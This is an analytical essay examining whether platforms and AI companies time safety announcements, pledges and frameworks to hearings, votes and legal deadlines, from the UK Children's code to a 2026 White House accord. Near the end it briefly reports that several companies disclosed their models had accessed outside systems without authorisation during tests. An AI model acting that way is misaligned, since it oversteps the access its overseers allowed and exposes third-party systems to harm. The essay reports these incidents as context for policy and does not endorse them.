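A rise in commitments before an event doesn't prove that companies were trying to forestall legislation, because they may also be complying early with a law that is about to take effect. Commitments around the dates when laws take effect should therefore be counted separately from those around hearings and votes. Commitments made after a hearing can also be political, because senators sometimes persuade a witness to make one.

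Postponed hearings are more informative because, when a committee moves a hearing for its own reasons, the date changes but the scandal and the state of the product don't. The child exploitation hearing moved from 6 December 2023 to 31 January 2024, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce January 2024 Hearing with Five Big Tech CEOs* lists Meta, X, TikTok, Snap and Discord as the companies involved. If companies time announcements to hearings, they should have made few in the week before the original date and many in the week before the new one. Snap's endorsement of KOSA in late January fits that pattern, but one endorsement is far too little evidence. A study would need a set of postponed hearings, excluding any that a committee moved because of a company's promise.

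Another test is to compare companies that had a witness at the hearing with companies that did not. Google's chief executive was not among the five witnesses, although YouTube faced much the same public concern about children. If only the companies with a witness made announcements that week, the hearing would explain the timing better than public concern would.

A researcher can also compare safety announcements with the same companies' announcements on other subjects, such as video-editing tools or advertising. Suppose 40% of safety announcements fall inside the windows. If 39% of the unrelated ones do too, the companies simply publish more in those weeks, but if only 20% do, safety announcements are more concentrated in the windows than other news. This comparison accounts for recesses, holidays and trade shows without modeling them separately. It could mislead if a company holds back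 its other news during a hearing week to avoid bad publicity, so the raw counts matter as well as the percentages.

Joint pledges whose dates are set by the host need a separate analysis. Counting the White House accord of September 2026 as six promises, one for each signatory, would put six entries on a day that the White House chose, and would make the companies look as if they had coordinated their timing when they had only attended. The researcher can leave such pledges out of the main test and then ask separately whether governments schedule signings near their own legislative events. If a company publishes an extra promise of its own a few days before the signing, that promise belongs in the main test.

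Safer Internet Day, a campaign in early February, and the start of the school year in August and September give platforms a reason unrelated to legislation to talk about children every year. In 2024, Safer Internet Day fell on 6 February, six days after the hearing with the five chief executives, so a count of promises in the week after the hearing would have included announcements that companies had planned months before. Donges and colleagues had the same problem with the rainy season, which brings both floods and disease to tropical countries every year and can make unrelated events look connected. For promises, the obvious control is to compare that week with the same week in years without a hearing.

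### Why press reports are a biased sample

News stories about suspicious timing are a biased sample, although collecting and counting them would be much quicker. Reporters notice an announcement's timing when it is close to a hearing, but nobody writes a story about a safety feature that arrived 40 days from the nearest one. Thorbecke (2021), in *Instagram rolls out features to protect young users amid mounting controversies*, wrote that the December announcement "notably" came one day before Mosseri's testimony, and Michigan Public put the hearing in its headline. A collection of these stories therefore leaves out announcements that came far from any hearing, and it may count the same announcement several times.

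Platforms announce so many changes that some are likely to fall near a hearing by chance. Decode Democracy's *All Change, No Fix* (2021) counted 321 policy changes related to disinformation and democracy at nine platforms between August 2019 and January 2021. Facebook made 110 of them, or about one every five days. If Facebook's changes had fallen on random days, about three-quarters of all seven-day windows would have contained at least one, and about 18% of hearings would have had one the day before. The changes actually came in bursts, so the true figures would be somewhat lower, but a reporter who checked the week before a hearing would still usually have found one.

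Decode Democracy, an advocacy group, compared the changes with a timeline of events such as the pandemic and the 2020 election, and concluded that platforms "invariably" react to crises and public pressure. Matching dates by eye can't support "invariably", particularly over 18 months with so many crises, though the conclusion may be largely right.

Axios' *What the Big Tech hearings really accomplished* (2021) stated flatly that companies "now use hearings to time policy announcements", and quoted several congressional aides. Its reporters may well have heard this from people who knew, which gives the claim some weight. But they offered no count, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. A fair test would leave out the cases that first made people suspicious and use announcements from later years.

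### What researchers have tested

The closest evidence about Congress concerns American companies in general. Huang (2023), in *The Politics of CSR Activity*, studied press releases on corporate social responsibility, meaning environmental and social good works, from 7,478 companies between 2004 and 2017. Companies became more likely to issue these releases when a senator from their home state chaired the Senate's environment committee or its health, education and labor committee. The increase came mainly from releases about less costly activities, which fits the idea that companies wanted to look good to the senator without spending much.

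A state whose senator chairs an environment committee may differ from other states in many ways, so Huang also looked at 43 cases where a senator left a relevant committee for reasons unlikely to involve local companies, such as sudden death or a job in the administration. In the three months afterwards, companies in that state became 12.2% less likely to issue these releases. Like a postponed hearing, these departures changed the politics while leaving the companies' circumstances mostly the same. The result doesn't cover the week before a vote, but it is good evidence that some companies adjust public announcements that are easy to make according to who sits on committees.

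Conway and colleagues, by contrast, found that corporate stances did not follow the electoral cycle and were only weakly related to lobbying. Stances rose in the month when news coverage or Google searches on the same issue peaked, then faded. This supports the idea that commitments and legislative events share a cause. Three technology companies, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, were among the ten companies that took the most stances. But the study compared stances with elections, not with hearings or markups, and most of its issues have little to do with these companies' main business. Rules on how a platform treats teenagers would affect that business directly, so there is more reason to expect companies to time those commitments deliberately.

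Bad press also matters for safety decisions. *Reddit and the Fourth Estate* (2021) examined when Reddit's administrators intervened against communities with toxic content. Once the researchers accounted for media pressure and pressure from inside Reddit, the level of toxicity no longer helped explain the interventions. Hearings tend to come when press coverage is already bad, so a study of the legislative calendar would have to compare weeks with and without hearings that had similar amounts of critical coverage.

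## When platforms announced child-safety and election measures

Nobody has compared platforms' safety announcements with a base rate, but two research groups have listed them. The longer list is in Steve Wood's *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024). Wood, a former deputy head of the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, logged 128 changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap made between 2017 and early 2024 to protect children's privacy and safety. Forty-two came in 2021, the year the UK's Children's code took full effect, and Wood concludes that the code drove significant design changes.

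### The British code and the peak of 2021

Wood searched the four companies' websites and press coverage for announcements, then recorded the year and type of each change. Meta made 61 of the changes, TikTok 31, Google 25 and Snap 11. Across the four companies, 63 changes altered default settings or built a protection permanently into the product, 37 were tools that users or parents have to switch on, 21 gave people information, and seven improved support, such as ways to report abuse.

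The list is probably incomplete. Wood also asked 50 companies in writing what they had changed and why, and only eight replied. Some told the research team about changes they had never announced.

Wood oversaw the code's development while at the ICO. The study came from a research centre funded by the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group whose founder, Beeban Kidron, had introduced the measure in the House of Lords. The people counting the changes therefore had a stake in the code's success, so their count is worth checking.

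The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code is a useful case because companies knew the deadline well in advance. A 2018 law required the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) to write the code, the ICO consulted on a draft in 2019, and companies then had a 12-month grace period that ended on 2 September 2021. If companies were complying early, their changes should have come before that date and followed the text of the code.

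The platforms' changes fit the code well. The code calls for high privacy by default, and in July 2021 Instagram began making new accounts private for everyone under 16, or under 18 in certain countries. It also calls for location tracking to be off by default, and Google turned off location history for under-18s without letting them turn it back on. The code restricts profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like or do, and Instagram stopped letting advertisers target under-18s by their interests.

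Changes to defaults also became much more common in 2021. Only 12 of the 63 came before that year, and 25 came during it. Until then, the companies had mostly added tools.

### Recounting 2021

Wood's published list gives the year of each change but not the day, and it has a separate entry for each change in a blog post. One TikTok post accounts for seven of the 42 changes for 2021, and one Instagram post accounts for four. Counting the linked web pages instead of the individual changes makes the peak much smaller.

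| Year | Changes in Wood's list | Web pages they link to (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10 | 9 |
| 2021 | 42 | 19 |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 |
| 2023 | 30 | 16 |

The companies announced more than four times as many changes in 2021 as in 2020. They published about twice as many announcement pages as in 2020 and only slightly more than in 2023, but each announcement in 2021 contained more changes on average, as one would expect if the companies were working through a long list of requirements with one deadline.

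The dates of the main posts show how the year went. These seven dates account for 30 of the 42 changes.

| Date in 2021 | Company | Changes | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January | TikTok | 7 | Private accounts by default for ages 13 to 15 |
| 16 March | Instagram | 2 | Limits on adults messaging teenagers |
| 27 July | Instagram | 4 | Private accounts by default, less ad targeting |
| 10 August | Google and YouTube | 9 | Location history, autoplay and private uploads |
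| 12 August | TikTok | 3 | Direct messages off by default for ages 16 and 17 |
| 30 August | Instagram | 1 | Asking users for their birthday |
| 7 December | Instagram | 4 | Limits on tagging teenagers, reminders to take a break |

Wood's figure of 21 changes in the summer or early autumn appears in a passage about the 25 changes to defaults, but it makes more sense as a share of all 42 changes that year, about 20 of which date from July to September. At most 15 of the 25 changes to defaults could have come in the summer or early autumn, because seven come from TikTok's January post, one from Instagram's March post and two from its December post. About half of the year's changes therefore came in the season of the deadline, rather than over four-fifths of the changes to defaults.

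A rough test can use 16 announcements from the 19 pages. It excludes an undated help page and a YouTube post from 2019, and counts Google's two posts of 10 August as one announcement. Six of the 16 came in July or August. Those months make up 17% of the year, so if the timing were random, they would contain 2.7 announcements on average, and six or more about 4% of the time.

That result is weaker than it looks, because it tests a season that Wood had already identified from the same data. One of the six announcements, Instagram's August controls on abusive comments, also had another obvious cause in the racist abuse of England footballers after the European Championship final in July. The dates give some support to the idea that platforms were complying early, but the match between their changes and the text of the code is better evidence.

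Wood counts Instagram's December post in the 2021 total, and so treats it as part of the peak around the British code. But the company published it three months after the code took effect and one day before the head of Instagram testified in the US Senate. The same four changes could therefore be evidence for either explanation, the British code or the Senate hearing.

### A second count of the same changes

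The other list looks like independent support for Wood's conclusion. In *UK Age-Appropriate Design Code Impact Assessment*, Mootz and Blocker (2024) counted 91 changes at six services (YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, Amazon's marketplace and Google Search) between May 2018 and September 2023. Children and Screens, the research institute that employs Mootz and Blocker, attributed the changes to the code.

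The method made this result almost inevitable, because the researchers included a change only if it brought a platform closer to compliance with the code, and then attributed the changes to the code. They did not compare these changes with changes on other subjects, or with what platforms would have done anyway. They also counted each update within an announcement separately wherever they could, so their total has the same problem as Wood's.

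One of their examples is an Instagram post about a filter for bullying comments. Wood's list dates the same post to 2018, a year before the ICO published a draft of the code. Instagram could have anticipated some kind of regulation by then, but the ICO had not yet published any text to comply with.

The two counts are not independent either. Before finishing his own list, Wood checked it against the 91 changes and added a few he had missed, so the agreement between the counts mostly shows that both teams read the same company blogs. Children and Screens' *UK's Age-Appropriate Design Code Ushers in Nearly 100 Safe Digital Space Changes* acknowledges that the study did not check whether the platforms had done what they announced.

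### How the companies explained their changes

Companies rarely named a law when they announced a change. Wood found five references to legislation across all 128 changes. Four were to the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which took full effect in February 2024, one was to an EU directive on video services, and none was to the British code. Wood suggests that companies avoid crediting a law because they fear encouraging more laws.

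The platforms were more open with parliaments. In September 2020, a year before the deadline, Theo Bertram of TikTok told a House of Commons committee that the code was "already changing our business operations". TikTok made younger teenagers' accounts private four months later. In September 2021, Google told the committee examining Britain's online safety bill in writing that it had added protections for children and teenagers "to comply with the ICO Age-Appropriate Design Code".

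These statements are good evidence of early compliance, although the companies had reasons to make them. Google was asking Parliament to clarify another bill, and a record of obeying the last law would make lawmakers more receptive to its objections. Bertram's statement is more convincing because he made it before most of the changes.

Meta's announcements instead presented protections as the company's own initiative. Antigone Davis denied that a law had prompted Teen Accounts, but that was a later product, so her denial doesn't settle why Instagram changed its defaults in 2021. Still, the split between under-16s and under-18s "in certain countries" is hard to explain by what parents wanted, and Meta seems to have based it on local rules.

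Wood's comparison of what companies told parliaments with what they did also shows that their enthusiasm was limited. The platforms criticised the code in the 2019 consultation. By 2021 they were praising it and complaining that the new online safety bill did not match it closely enough, particularly on age checks. In October 2021 Michael Beckerman of TikTok told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had "voluntarily implemented much of" the code in the United States. Jennifer Stout of Snap said her company was looking at how to apply it in other markets.

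California then passed its own version in 2022. NetChoice, a trade body whose members include all four companies, sued to block it and won an injunction in 2023. A trade body does not always speak for every member, but the lawsuit makes it hard to read the earlier praise as support for such a law in America. A company that has already paid to comply with a British rule loses little by praising it, and may still want to avoid a similar California rule with its own penalties.

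Where companies applied a change can also indicate why they made it. In 2023 TikTok stopped showing personalised ads based on activity to users aged 13 to 17 in the EU, and Snap restricted such ads for that age group in the EU and UK. Both announcements referred to the DSA, which bans ads to children based on profiling. These are clear examples of early compliance, because the companies limited the changes to places where European rules applied and cited the law.

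In the *Fortune* article *Here's why tech companies are suddenly focusing on child safety*, Hackett and Harty (2021) agreed that the British deadline mattered that summer, but thought companies were also trying to get ahead of future rules. American senators had introduced a bill to update the 1998 children's privacy law, and members of Congress had criticised chief executives over child safety. There had also been reports of sexual predators using the platforms.

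Those pressures were real, and they could explain why Apple, which is in neither count, announced plans that August to look for child abuse images on people's phones. They don't explain why so many of the other changes concerned privacy defaults, location and profiling, since a company trying to impress Congress could have chosen many other measures. Early compliance best explains the changes that match the code, though companies may also have hoped for some goodwill in Washington.

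### From defaults to parental tools

Wood repeated the study two years later. The new study is much broader, covering 108 changes across 70 social media, gaming and AI services from 2024 to 2026, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives*. Only five companies answered its requests for information, and several large ones said they lacked the resources.

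The totals of 128 and 108 are not comparable because the first covers four companies over about seven years and the second covers 70 platforms over about two. The mix of changes at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat can be compared. Before 2024, changes to defaults were the largest category at these companies. In the second study, their largest category was tools, led by parental controls, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety and privacy protections* (2026). Changes to defaults were still the largest category at the other platforms.

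The difference between a tool and a default matters for judging motive because a platform usually gives up less by adding a tool. A new default affects every teenager who doesn't change it, while a parental control affects only the families who find and use it, and few do. Snap told the Senate in 2024 that about 400,000 of its 60 million users under 18, or 0.67%, were using its parental controls. A company that wanted to be seen acting before a vote could therefore offer a new parental control while giving up little.

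There are less suspicious explanations. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, suggests that the big four had already built their main default protections and moved on to a category that is easier to announce and harder to verify. Newer companies may be doing now what the big four did in 2021. The 5Rights Foundation instead blames weak enforcement, arguing in *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* that the large platforms are leaving profitable but risky defaults alone.

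Both accounts could be right. Platforms had finished the easy changes to default settings, such as making accounts private, and those that remained, such as changes to feeds designed to hold attention, would have cost more money. Neither account depends on the legislative calendar. The published totals cover two years at a time, so they can't show whether the new tools came out near hearings.

The second study does find that companies named the law more often, at least for one kind of change. Posos Devrani reports that 46 of the 70 platforms used some method of checking or estimating age, and that many cited Britain's Online Safety Act as the reason. The Act requires platforms to keep children away from certain content, and the regulator Ofcom's codes on protecting children took effect in July 2025. By then the change was not voluntary for British users, and where the duty was explicit, companies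 had less reason to present it as their own idea.

The law was less clear for AI chatbots, and Wood's second study could not establish what had caused the changes. It suggests that American lawsuits over children's suicides may have contributed, as may new state bills.

### American hearings

The British code legally required companies to comply by a set date. A congressional hearing imposes no such duty, so early compliance cannot explain an announcement made just before one unless a separate law is coming. The best-known American announcements were still made close in time to the events associated with them.

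| Event | Announcement | Days before |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2017: first of three hearings on Russian interference | Twitter (24 October), Facebook (27 October) and Google (30 October) promise to disclose more about political ads | 7, 4 and 1 |
| 10 April 2018: Mark Zuckerberg's first Senate testimony | Facebook endorses the Honest Ads Act (6 April) | 4 |
| 30 September 2021: Antigone Davis testifies | Instagram pauses its plan for a children's version (27 September) | 3 |
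| 8 December 2021: Adam Mosseri testifies | Instagram's new protections for teenagers (7 December) | 1 |
| 31 January 2024: five chief executives testify | Meta restricts messages to teenagers and Snap endorses KOSA (25 January); X plans a moderation centre (26 January) | 6, 6 and 5 |
| 18 September 2024: House committee votes on KOSA | Instagram's Teen Accounts (17 September) | 1 |

These are the cases that people noticed, so they can't establish a pattern, but they differ in how well each explanation fits them.

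On 6 September 2017 Facebook disclosed that accounts linked to Russia had bought ads on its platform before the 2016 election. Two weeks later Zuckerberg promised to let users see who had paid for a political ad and which other ads the same page was running. On 19 October three senators introduced the Honest Ads Act. The bill would have required large platforms to keep a public file of political ads from anyone who spent more than $500, with information about the buyers.

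All three companies due to testify made promises in the week before the first hearing. Twitter planned a public centre for ads, Facebook gave details of an archive for ads about federal elections, and Google promised a report on election advertising and a public library of ads.

The Russian ads clearly led both companies and senators to take up the subject that autumn, but they don't explain why three companies made their announcements in the same seven days, nearly two months after Facebook's disclosure. The companies may have been partly copying one another, since none wanted to be the only witness without a plan, but that worry came from the hearing.

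The content of the promises also fits an attempt to forestall the bill fairly well, since they covered much of what it would have required but had no outside authority to enforce them. Facebook's October plan covered election ads, while the bill would also have covered ads about national political issues. Facebook added issue ads to its plan the following April, on the day it endorsed the bill and four days before Zuckerberg testified. By then it was also dealing with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of users. The bill died at the end of that Congress.

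Facebook's endorsement of the bill is hard to explain if its voluntary commitments were meant simply to forestall legislation. But the endorsement may have committed it to little more, since Facebook was already promising to do most of what the bill required.

The autumn of 2021 comes closest to a natural comparison, because senators questioned several companies about children within about ten weeks. The *Wall Street Journal* began publishing Facebook's internal research in mid-September. Instagram paused its plan for a children's version three days before Facebook's safety head, Antigone Davis, testified, and announced new protections a day before Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, did.

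On 26 October the same Senate subcommittee heard from Snap, TikTok and YouTube. Wood's list shows no changes at any of the three in the month before. TikTok's nearest posts came on 14 September and 17 November, YouTube's main changes dated from August, and Snap's only entry for the year came in January. The list is incomplete, so the companies may have announced something it omits, but no obvious announcement preceded the hearing.

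The scandal was also about Instagram, which may be why it acted and the others did not. But neither the scandal nor the unfinished parental controls explain why Instagram chose 7 December, and Mosseri's appearance had been public for about two weeks. Deliberate timing is easier to believe here than in any other American case.

Three of the five companies whose chief executives were called to testify on 31 January 2024 made child-safety announcements in the week before. Meta began blocking messages to younger teenagers from people they neither followed nor were connected to. Snap endorsed KOSA. X said it would hire 100 moderators for a new centre in Austin, Texas, that would work partly on child exploitation.

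Wood instead explains the Meta change as one of a flurry that came after Britain and the EU had settled the scope of their new laws. Britain had passed its Online Safety Act three months earlier, and the final stage of the DSA was three weeks away. The DSA date is less relevant because the rules had already applied to the largest platforms, including Instagram, since the previous August. Meta may have made the change to comply with the British law, but Ofcom was still months from publishing its draft codes on protecting children, so Meta had no detailed British text to follow.

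Meta also made announcements throughout the month. On 9 January it announced limits on what teenagers could see, on 18 January night-time reminders to log off, and on 25 January the message settings. Wood logged seven Meta changes for the first quarter of 2024, compared with 12 for all of 2023. With so many announcements, one was likely to fall in the week before the hearing. The number of announcements in January was unusual, but a seven-day window is too short to test whether the hearing caused it.

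Snap had expanded its parental tools on 11 January, outside the seven-day window. X's plan and Snap's endorsement of KOSA are better candidates for deliberate timing, since neither required a finished product.

**Teen Accounts, September 2024.** The gap was one day, as in December 2021, but the evidence for deliberate timing is weaker because the committee gave short notice of its vote. Meta had probably chosen its announcement date before that notice, although its lobbyists might have heard about the vote earlier from people in Congress.

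The features of Meta's Teen Accounts are more suggestive of an attempt to forestall legislation. They included some of the protections that the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) called for, while the bill's duty of care would have left Meta open to legal action over the design of its products. But the features are also consistent with Meta wanting one product to satisfy several countries' rules.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

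In 2025, two AI chatbot companies announced child-safety measures within a day of related action in the US Senate. On 16 September, a Senate subcommittee heard from parents whose children had died or come to harm after using chatbots. The same day, OpenAI announced plans to estimate users' ages and give teenagers a more restricted version of ChatGPT. On 28 October, senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, and the next day Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

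Both companies were facing lawsuits from bereaved families, so in each case the announcement and the legislative action could plausibly share a cause. OpenAI's announcement, made on the morning of a hearing, looks similar to the earlier Instagram cases. Character.AI's is harder to read as a token substitute for a law, because the company adopted the demanding part of the bill and stopped offering teenagers a central part of its service. That looks more like preparation for a rule it expected, or an attempt to limit its liability in court.

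In Britain, the regulator Ofcom challenged the large platforms in 2026 to make their services safer for children, and it published their responses in May. CARE's *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026) reports that Roblox promised to let parents switch off chat entirely for under-16s. Meta said it would hide teenagers' lists of connections by default and use AI to detect sexualised messages from adults. TikTok and YouTube did not commit to significant changes to their feeds, which they said were already safe. Ofcom disagreed and called feeds "children's primary pathway to harm".

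The UK government was also consulting on further measures that spring, in *Growing up online*. The timing of the May promises is weak evidence about either process, because the companies were responding to a regulator's request. The differences between their responses are more useful. Companies under similar public pressure offered new controls on chat and contacts, but Ofcom did not get the change it most wanted, which was to the feeds that keep people watching.

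### What could explain the hearings

The British code had a deadline, its text matches the changes platforms made, and companies testified that they were complying with it. Platforms also made announcements close to American hearings, and the content of some suggests a connection, but there is no complete list of announcements and no comparable testimony from the companies. It is still unclear whether platforms time their promises to hearings.

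If platforms do time their announcements to the legislative calendar, they may not be trying to stop a bill. A chief executive who has to answer senators on live television will want something new to talk about, and the hearing gives staff a deadline for producing it. This would explain why Instagram made promises in December 2021, before KOSA was introduced, and why companies announced plans they had not yet carried out. If this explanation is right, companies should make announcements before hearings where an executive testifies, even when no bill is close to passing, and make few before committee votes, where no executive has to appear. If companies are trying to forestall legislation, most announcements should come when a bill has a real chance of passing.

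## When AI companies signed joint pledges and published safety frameworks

Instagram chose when to announce Teen Accounts, but AI companies have made many of their best-known safety promises together, on days that a government or another host chose. The timing of those promises often reveals more about the host than about the companies. The companies did choose when to publish some of their safety frameworks and when to announce protections for teenagers.

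### Joint pledges and the nearest legislative dates

The first large joint pledge grew out of meetings between the White House and the AI industry. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and in June Biden consulted AI experts in San Francisco, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. On 21 July seven companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models before release and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that the companies had agreed to some third-party oversight but had not specified who would audit them or hold them accountable.

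In that day's fact sheet, *Biden Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House also promised an executive order and work on bipartisan legislation. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple joined in July 2024.

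The table puts these and later pledges next to a nearby step by a legislature or government.

| Date | Pledge | Nearby legislative or government step | Who set the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments, seven companies | 25 July: Anthropic's chief executive testifies in the Senate | White House |
| 12 September 2023 | White House commitments, eight more companies | Same day: Nvidia and Microsoft executives testify in the Senate | White House |
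| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park summit: companies agree to work with governments on testing new models | 30 October: US executive order on AI | UK government |
| 16 February 2024 | Munich accord on deceptive AI in elections, 20 companies | 17 February: the EU's Digital Services Act takes full effect | Companies chose the Munich Security Conference, which had fixed dates |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul summit: 16 companies promise to publish safety frameworks | Same day: EU governments approve the AI Act, and California's Senate passes an AI safety bill | UK and South Korean governments |
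| 26 July 2024 | White House commitments, Apple | 31 July: a Senate committee approves several AI bills | White House |
| 10 February 2025 | Paris summit: deadline for the frameworks promised at Seoul | 2 February: the AI Act's first bans apply | French government |
| 19 February 2026 | New Delhi summit: companies promise to share usage data and test models in more languages | 20 February: Indian rules on labelling AI content take effect | Indian government |
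| 29 September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, six companies | Same day: a senator blocks an AI safety bill | White House |
| Reported 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | 30 November: the UK prime minister calls for global cooperation on AI | The hosts, after a meeting called by King Charles III |

Every pledge in the table came within about a week of some event, but this isn't evidence of clustering. The events come from the United States, the UK, the EU, California and India, so a match is easy to find. A match can also mean little, as with the Seoul pledge, which coincided with votes in Brussels and Sacramento. The summit's hosts controlled neither vote, and a promise to publish a policy by the following February could hardly have swayed either on the day.

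The Munich election accord is a partial exception to the rule that hosts set the dates. The companies wrote it and chose to present it at an annual security conference whose date they didn't control. They also had an obvious reason to act early in 2024. Many countries were about to vote, and in January someone had used a fake recording of Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire.

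Pledges that companies sign at summits cluster around summits by definition. Counting signatures instead of pledges would make the clustering look much stronger, because the three Biden rounds, Munich, Seoul and the Joint Commitment produced 58 signatures on six dates.

Comparing pledges with bills is more informative because whoever schedules a signing normally doesn't schedule the vote. If signings came just before votes more often than expected by chance, someone was probably watching the legislature, though it might have been the host rather than the companies.

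Each of the four White House signings came within five days of a hearing, a committee vote or a request on the Senate floor. In September 2023, Nvidia signed on the day its chief scientist testified to a Senate subcommittee, which gave the company a new promise to mention if senators asked. But Congress held so many AI hearings in 2023 that a signing in a working week was likely to fall near one.

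A deadline in Biden's executive order explains the July 2024 date better than the congressional calendar does. Biden had signed the promised order in October 2023, giving federal agencies 270 days to finish a set of tasks, and the 270th day was 26 July. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) announced the agencies' results and Apple's signature together.

Three of the four signings also came within about a week of the Senate leaving for a long recess. Officials and committees both try to finish work before a break, so signings and legislative events would fall close together even if neither side paid attention to the other.

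Bletchley raises a different problem because the government that hosted the summit would also have had to propose any British law. A House of Commons committee had urged ministers to include an AI bill in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative plans. The speech, given five days after the summit, contained no such bill. But Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had said a week before the summit that Britain would not rush to regulate, so the companies' agreement is unlikely to have changed his mind.

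### Safety frameworks

A company can publish a safety framework whenever it likes, so frameworks should be a better test of timing than joint pledges. But most of the first ones came out close to a summit. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. Meta published one on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. Microsoft followed on 8 February, and Amazon and xAI on 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened.

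Including Anthropic and OpenAI, seven large developers published a first framework between September 2023 and February 2025. Five of them did so on a summit's opening day or in the seven days before it. These eight-day windows for Bletchley, Seoul and Paris cover 24 days, about 5% of the period. If the publication dates were random, fewer than one of the seven would fall in them on average.

That is strong evidence of clustering, which the Seoul promise explains. The companies had promised there to publish frameworks by the next summit, and four of them did so just before the deadline. Google DeepMind published its first framework before the Seoul promise, but the hosts must have been discussing the text of the promise with companies by then.

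The two frameworks published outside summits don't fit well with an attempt to influence Congress. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, a week after the Senate hearing with Nvidia and Microsoft. A company that wanted to shape the hearing would have published before it. OpenAI published its framework on 18 December, when Congress was about to leave for Christmas. Ten days earlier, EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, and a month earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. OpenAI could have been responding to either event, or it could have published the framework then because it was ready.

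Two cases are too few to settle the question. Legislators can also learn from a published framework what they could require, much as they could from DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs. The EU and California later required large developers to write similar documents, so if the companies meant their frameworks to prevent such rules, they did not succeed.

One other promise from this period does belong in a test of the congressional calendar, because the companies chose the date themselves. On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research. The announcement came one day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified in the Senate, and five days after the White House signing, where the same four companies had promised to share information about risks. The forum looks more like a follow-up to that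 promise than a reaction to the hearing.

### What six companies signed in September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. News reports also call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as two pages long, with one page for signatures.

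The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, should have four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It looks for risks involving cybersecurity, biology and chemical threats, and makes sure that the models do not hack into other systems.
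2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that there might eventually be good reason to write the four layers into law, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The White House announced no means of enforcement. Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch that day, but Amazon did not sign.

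The promise to have an outside auditor is more specific than its equivalent in the 2023 commitments. Each company would still hire its own auditor, and the longest published extracts, in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), include no requirement to publish the findings.

The bill that failed in the Senate the same day would have given the government much more power. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called it the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department.

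| | Joint Commitment | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the company | Its own staff, an outside auditor and a committee of its board | The AI Safety Board |
| Standards | Companies develop them at regular meetings | The board sets technical standards and security controls that it can enforce |
| Government access to new models | None required | At least 45 days before release |
| Safety incidents | The company fixes the problems it finds | The company reports within 30 days, or 72 hours if national security is in imminent danger |

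The companies promised the measures they could run themselves and left out government access, mandatory reporting and outside enforcement. One would expect those omissions from an attempt to forestall a law, but they would also appear if the White House, which did not want new rules, had drafted a text that six rival companies could all accept quickly.

The wording also points to a shared cause. Mascellino connects the clause about hacking to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of unauthorised access. Senator Andy Kim cited the same incidents on the Senate floor in support of Warner's bill. The incidents explain why the White House and the Senate were both dealing with AI safety that month, but not why both acted on the same Tuesday.

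### 29 September 2026, hour by hour

Warner's bill was one of several efforts in the Senate. On 10 September, a separate bipartisan bill looked close to introduction (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). A day later, its negotiators were disagreeing about how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Their draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

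Axios reported on 24 September that Trump would meet AI executives on the 29th. Warner had planned to ask the Senate to pass his bill on the 24th, according to *Warner says AI safety can't wait* (Belmore, 2026), but the request that Cruz blocked came on the 29th, the day scheduled for Trump's meeting.

Few events that day have an exact time. Most times below are when a report appeared, so the events happened earlier. All times are Eastern.

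- **4:43 am.** Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks were at a standstill. Their sources were the negotiators themselves, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The committee would not act before the November election.
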